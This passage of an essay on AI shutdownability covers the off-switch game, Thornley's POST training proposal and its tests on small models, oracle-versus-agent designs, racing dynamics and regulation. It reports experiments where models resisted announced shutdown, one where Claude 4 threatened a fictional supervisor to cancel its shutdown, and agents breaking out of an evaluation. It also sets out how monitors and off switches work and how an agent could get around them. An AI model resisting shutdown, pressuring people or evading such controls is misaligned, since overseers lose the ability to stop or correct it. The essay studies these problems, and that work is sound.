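| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

An AI that is 95 per cent confident should ignore a person who errs one time in ten. This is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone. But an AI may also be very confident and wrong, and the game then gives it no reason to listen. A more capable AI may also have good reason to view adults much as the car views the toddler.

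Designers could make the AI less confident about what people want, but if it is too unsure, it can't choose useful actions to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this uncertainty reduced the AI's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

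The AI must also be uncertain about the goal itself. Soares and colleagues had earlier described an AI that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist when people tried to switch it off to stop the drugging. Its uncertainty about the means wouldn't help, because its designers' mistake was in the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap. If the AI can learn what people want in some other way, it might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

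### Training an AI not to care how long it runs

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when they must give something up to do so. In a preprint of the paper, Thornley adds that more patient agents will give up more.

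Indifference to shutdown is usually fragile, because an agent leaves the button alone only when it values a short run and a long run exactly equally. Imagine an agent that makes paperclips and is indifferent between a short run with 50 paperclips and a long run with 80. If the long run yields 81 instead, the agent prefers it and has a reason to resist shutdown, and if only the short run improves, to 51, the agent has a reason to seek shutdown.

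Thorstad objects that this leaves out what an AI learns when people ask it to stop. Thorstad's dog would like to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. Similarly, an AI could prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop once someone asks, because it cares about the request or takes it as a warning. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad thinks someone who expects a catastrophe has to explain why an AI would care so little about an urgent warning.

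Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, agrees that developers should try to train AI to do what people want and to dislike resisting shutdown. But both aims depend on complicated human preferences. For example, resisting shutdown includes manipulating a user to avoid it, but not avoiding it by doing good work. Thornley therefore wants a simpler third line of defence in case the first two fail.

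The proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition that Thornley calls POST. The paperclip agent would always choose 81 paperclips over 80 in a long run, but it would choose at random between a short run and a long one, however many paperclips each yields. Thornley uses "preference" only to describe these choices. People can have similar preferences. Someone might always choose mint ice cream with chocolate chips over plain mint, but choose at random between pistachio and either kind of mint.

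Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores the probabilities of different run lengths when it plans, so it never gives anything up to change them. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an AI writing a speech for a mayor. The AI has a 60 per cent chance of being shut down early, with a speech that scores 4, and a 40 per cent chance of being shut down later, with one that scores 9. It can reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 30 per cent, but the effort lowers the scores to 3 and 8.

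An ordinary agent compares the averages. Leaving the shutdown time alone gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6, and interfering gives 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5, so it interferes. An agent that ignores the probabilities compares only 3 with 4 and 8 with 9. Interfering is worse in both cases, so it leaves the shutdown time alone.

One worry is that other people could exploit such an agent through a series of trades, so that it pays for something it could have had for free. The agent might then change its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it can avoid being exploited by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but that matters little if developers can train an AI to do it.

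### Tests on small models

To train this behaviour, developers give an agent the same task many times and reduce its reward each time it chooses a run length it has chosen before. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as it can in that time. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this on very simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*.

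Cullen and colleagues then tested the method on neural networks that collect coins in small mazes and can press a button to delay the end of the run. In new mazes, agents trained this way collected about 74 per cent of the available value for the run length they chose, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for agents with an ordinary reward. The researchers hadn't expected this and suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training mazes.

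They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written scenarios. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run 99.5 per cent of the time and Llama 79 per cent. Afterwards, both chose it about half the time. The more important test used 500 scenarios like the mayor's speech, which were unlike anything in the training. Qwen's average probability of interfering with the shutdown time fell from 62 to 30 per cent, and Llama's fell from 42 to 23 per cent. Before training, each model was more likely to interfere than not in more than half of the scenarios. Afterwards, that was true in less than 1 per cent of them.

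This is good evidence that the training generalises to some extent. However, a 30 per cent chance of paying to delay shutdown is far from zero, and the models only answered multiple-choice questions. Llama also became reluctant to interfere when interfering would have improved the result for both run lengths. In an earlier version with a smaller Llama model, where interfering meant influencing a human overseer, the rate of interference in such cases fell from 91 to 47 per cent.

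Thorstad's main objection is that the agent gives up reward. If a short run earns 1 coin and pressing a button would give the agent time to collect 1,000, it still chooses the short run half the time. The 74 per cent figure leaves out this loss because it compares the agent only with others that run for the same time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to measure the loss directly. Thornley argues that agents that ignore the probabilities of different run lengths can still be useful. An agent that manages money, for instance, would try to earn as much as it could for its user in whatever time it had.

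This condition may also be no easier to instil than good goals. Its main advantage is that developers can easily observe how long a run lasts, so they are unlikely to reward the wrong thing. But the condition covers only shutdown. Thornley doesn't require the agent to repair a broken switch or accept changes to its goals, both of which a corrigible AI would do.

### What happened when researchers announced a shutdown

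In experiments, larger language models sometimes prevent their own shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, reported the best-known of these experiments in 2025 and 2026. Thorstad describes how they gave 13 models a series of maths problems and, partway through, told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

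OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task reduced its rate to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the researchers told Grok 4 to put the shutdown instruction above all others.

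*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was moved to the system prompt. This is a standing instruction that ranks above what the user types, and developers normally put their most important rules there. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), resistance reached 97 per cent in some runs despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

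These three models came out in 2025, and their developers have since released more capable ones, so the rates may not apply to current systems. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes a newer test, from December 2025, in which Palisade put an AI in control of a robot. The researchers saw some resistance even though the instructions allowed shutdown. Thorstad also recounts an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened a fictional supervisor to get a planned shutdown cancelled.

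### Survival or finishing the job?

The maths experiments don't show that the models value their own survival. The researchers had told them to finish a set of problems, and shutdown would have stopped them from finishing. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with three leading models and clearer instructions. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when they explained how to comply with the shutdown, and also when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that cared about its own survival should have resisted more after hearing that, so this is good evidence that confusion about the task caused much of the original behaviour.

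Confusion is a weaker explanation for Grok 4's behaviour, because it resisted shutdown in two thirds of runs even after the researchers had told it to put shutdown ahead of its task. Thorstad replies that Grok 4 was one of 13 models, that other researchers already considered it unusually risky, and that the task involved no significant harm. A model that resists shutdown to finish maths problems might behave very differently if it were told that continuing would kill people.

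Other researchers try to separate the two explanations by changing which system is at risk. In a test that *Existential Indifference* attributes to Migliarini and colleagues (2026), a model has to decide whether a new program should replace an old one. The model is sometimes the old program and sometimes the new one. If it invents costs of switching when it is about to be replaced but dismisses the same costs when it is the replacement, the researchers infer that it favours itself. No unfinished task can explain the difference, but the model may be imitating how people defend their jobs. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that choosing to keep running in such a test doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive. It also mentions work by Potter and colleagues on models that act to preserve another model, which a concern for their own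 survival wouldn't easily explain.

The right remedy depends on why the models resist shutdown. If they are confused, developers can write clearer instructions and include more shutdown requests in training, though this may not be enough in an emergency, when people might not have time to explain themselves. If a model has a stable preference for continuing, clearer wording may only change how it resists. Resisting shutdown in order to complete a task isn't harmless either, because the chess robot disables its switch for the same reason.

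*The Law of Stop* stresses that the experiments show such behaviour is possible, not that it is common. It also points out that a language model's output does nothing until another program carries it out. Developers can therefore put the off switch in that program, so that a shutdown doesn't depend on the model's compliance. An agent that can edit the program, or persuade someone to, could still get around the switch.

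## What is lost by restricting an AI, and who would accept the loss?

An off switch hardly reduces an AI's usefulness until somebody presses it, but many other safeguards make an AI less useful every day. A company that limits its AI to giving advice has to pay people to read the advice and act on it, while a competitor's AI may do the work itself. If the difference is large, few companies will choose the restricted version, however safe it is.

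### The case for AI that only advises

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

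In Karnofsky's account, both a tool and an agent use the data they have to calculate which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it along with its likely effects and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can build a tool by leaving the action out. Such a tool is an oracle without goals, and Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, because it has no instruction to maximise anything in the world.

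Yudkowsky replied that "show people the plan" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into a safe program. A chess computer's full reason for moving a pawn is a search through billions of positions, which nobody can read. A useful tool therefore has to choose a short explanation, and its designers need a rule for scoring explanations. If the score depends on how well things turn out, a false explanation can score highly by getting the user to do the right thing. If it depends on whether the user's expectations come true, the tool could score highly by telling a patient that treatment is hopeless, because the patient might give up and make the prediction come true.

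This is a good objection to tools whose plans are too complicated for people to check, but it hardly applies to route planning. Yudkowsky also allowed, in the comments on Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, that there may be some difference in safety between tools and agents.

Karnofsky had also suspected that the distinction explained why so few AI experts worried about the goals of advanced AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he reports that he dropped this explanation after getting to know the field. He had come to think that no established field had the relevant expertise.

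### Why agents may win

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more profitable and more intelligent than tools. The argument about profit starts from the slowest step in a process, which limits how fast the process can run. Suppose an AI writes a change to a program in one minute and an engineer reviews it in nine. Making the AI ten times as fast shortens the process from 10 minutes to 9.1, but removing the engineer shortens it to one minute.

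The engineer may also contribute less as the AI improves. Branwen cites "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves, but later players mainly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, players increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

The argument about intelligence is that an agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose one of a pipeline's 1,024 sections is leaking, and a pressure reading at any valve shows which side of that valve the leak is on. Ten readings at evenly spaced valves, all chosen in advance, narrow the leak down to about 93 sections. An AI that chooses each valve after seeing the previous reading can find the leaking section with ten readings, because each one halves the number of sections left.

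Karnofsky's partial answer to this was that a tool can recommend the next reading and let a person take it. The tool then learns just as much as the agent but has to wait for a person ten times, so the agent's only advantage in this example is speed. The answer works less well when an AI chooses among millions of training examples, because nobody could approve each choice.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether buyers need a general agent. They want a translation, a proof or a spacecraft design, and separate AI services could provide each one. One service could develop new services. Some would still be agents, but with limited tasks. Developers could test each component by itself and have independent systems check one another's work. Drexler also expects a component optimised for one task to have no resources to spare for planning to take over the world.

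This is plausible for a translation program, but developers haven't kept to such narrow systems. OpenAI used a general model on the Navier–Stokes problem because it already had one. Drexler acknowledges that there is no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and that good AI services would make dangerous agents easier to build.

### Turning an oracle into an agent

A programmer can turn an oracle into an agent with a short loop:

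1. Ask the oracle, "What should be done next to reach X?"
2. Carry out the answer.
3. Add the result to the oracle's data and return to step 1.

If an oracle's answers are carried out automatically, the system as a whole acts even though the oracle only answers questions. People already automate ordinary software in this way. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described routinely writing programs that answer a question, then letting the reliable ones act with as little human input as possible, and said the results could still be surprising even after long experience.

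People might also build an agent because a tool advises it. *Tools want to become agents* points out that anyone who asks an AI for the best plan has that AI as an unusually powerful resource, so the best plan may be to have the AI act.

The system in the loop can be unsafe even if the oracle is honest. Suppose X is "win as many of the next 100 chess games as possible", and the oracle is honest and has no goals. In the earlier example of the chess robot, disabling the off switch raised the expected number of wins from 72 to 89.1, so the oracle would recommend disabling it. The system would then avoid shutdown because of the goal in the question, even though the oracle has no interest in survival.

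Ending the oracle's reward after each answer doesn't prevent this either, because the loop pursues X for as long as it runs, even though the oracle gains nothing from later events. A box also fails if the program carries out answers in the outside world, and no human is left to read the answers and perhaps refuse to act on them.

A short list of approved answers still gives some protection, because a program limited to 32 approved actions can never take any other. But ten steps allow 32¹⁰ sequences, or about 10¹⁵, too many for anyone to review. The counterfactual oracle is poorly suited to the loop, because when its answer stays hidden, nobody carries out the recommended action, so there is no result to score.

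Safeguards that check actions are the most likely to keep working when a system is allowed to act. A tripwire, a simplex monitor or an off switch in the surrounding program can do so, provided the system can't use its actions to disable it. Bengio's planned agents would rely on this kind of check, with a predictor estimating the harm from each action.

### What each design costs

Each design has a different main cost. The examples come from cases discussed earlier.

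| Design | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed oracle | Slower answers | An engineer spends nine minutes reviewing one minute of AI work |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Excluded answers | Utah's acne AI can't prescribe a ninth medicine |
| Oracle with a proof checker | Excluded questions | No checker can decide the retirement age |
| Counterfactual oracle | Lost answers, slow learning | Nobody reads one answer in 100, and the oracle learns only from those |
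| Tripwire | False stops, idle time | The alarm stops about 1,000 harmless runs to catch 10 dangerous ones |
| Simplex architecture | A weaker backup | Civil servants can't take over a tax system that only the AI can run |

How much these losses matter depends on the use. Branwen's argument about the slowest step can also support restrictions. If a drug trial takes six years and scientists spend a week reviewing the AI's proposal first, skipping the review saves only about 0.3 per cent of the time. But a trading firm that has to react within milliseconds can't wait for human review.

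### What buyers get from agents

In 2026, AI companies sell their leading models as agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, attributes this simply to user demand.

One measure of what customers get is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR, the independent evaluator, measures task length by the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, most of them in software, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A customer can now hand over more than three working days of work with one instruction. But the model still fails half of the tasks of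 that length, so the customer needs a way to recognise the failures. Recognising them is easier on these tasks than in much other work because the answers can be checked.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. About a year later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This agent still falls short on most projects, but restricting it to giving advice would make it of little use to clients who pay for a finished product.

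However, people are still in charge of some of the most valuable work. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI, and much of it came from human researchers using AI as an assistant. Employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, although this figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

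A company can therefore gain a great deal from AI without giving up control of its research. This only partly supports the case for oracles, because an assistant that can edit files and run code is much less restricted than an AI that only answers questions. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

### A loss that Moonshot accepted

Developers sometimes give up an ability for safety. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

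The model therefore failed twice as many of the test's tasks, 19 per cent instead of 9.5. This is a loss for customers who use such skills to find weaknesses in their own systems. But most customers don't buy a model to attack computers, and the restriction didn't stop Kimi from competing. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Kimi led the open-weight models on one broad index in early December.

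The gain in safety was also limited. The restricted model is still far better at hacking than the previous Kimi model, which scored only 33 per cent. Because anyone can download the weights, other people can try to train the missing skills back in. Moonshot's decision shows that a developer will accept a modest loss in an ability that few customers pay for. It is much weaker evidence that a developer would give up agents, which many customers want.

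### Does a race punish caution?

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried in 2012 that a race to build powerful AI would reward whoever skipped the precautions. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen even if every company would prefer to be careful. Suppose two companies each choose whether to restrict their AI, with these annual profits in billions of dollars:

| | B restricts its AI | B doesn't |
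|---|---|---|
| **A restricts its AI** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **A doesn't** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Company A earns more without restrictions whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore drop their restrictions and earn 8, although they would have earned 10 if both had kept them.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours about a similar trap, in which a company that puts safety first expects to fall behind and become irrelevant. He also agreed with a rough estimate that adding a separate monitor as capable as the agent would double the computing cost. A company might accept that cost if its competitors paid it too. There is some sign of this in the response to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for a voluntary global slowdown after several AI hacking incidents in 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind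 and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed with it.

According to Wiblin, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, strongly rejects the view that developers race only because they feel forced to. If each company in the example expected to earn 12 instead of 8 when neither restricts its AI, both would prefer the race, and an agreement to slow down would have little appeal.

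The main reply to the 2012 worry is that restricted systems may be good enough for the most valuable uses. Drexler argues that basic research can move quickly without much human intervention because its results don't have to affect the world directly, and people can then guide how those results are used. The argument is convincing for a mathematical proof or a new alloy, where people can check the answer and a short delay does little harm. It is much less convincing for trading, cyber defence or war, where people relying on a slower system may lose before they can use its advice.

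In his 2012 post, Karnofsky argued that a programmer racing to launch an agent in order to gain power probably won't stop to use a theory of safe goals either. He therefore favoured security measures that prevent people from launching unsafe agents, which leaves open who would enforce them.

### What law and liability could change

A law can make restricting an AI more profitable than leaving it unrestricted. Suppose a government fines each company in the example $5 billion a year for running an unrestricted AI. If B restricts its AI, A earns $10 billion by restricting its own and $9 billion by not doing so. If B doesn't, A earns $4 billion with restrictions and $3 billion without. Both companies now do better with restrictions, provided the government can detect violations and neither company can move out of its jurisdiction.

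Liability for damage could have a similar effect. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports on a lawsuit over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If such claims succeed, omitting safeguards will become more expensive. But courts usually act after the harm, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets.

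Governments can also give companies access to a market in return for accepting restrictions, as Utah did with Nolla's acne AI. The short list limits what Nolla can sell, but Nolla couldn't sell this service at all without the state's permission.

To set sensible conditions, regulators need to know what an AI can do, but companies have commercial reasons to keep some of this secret. For example, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers advance faster. A law could require companies to show such evidence to a regulator in confidence, so that outsiders could check the conclusions without giving competitors the details.
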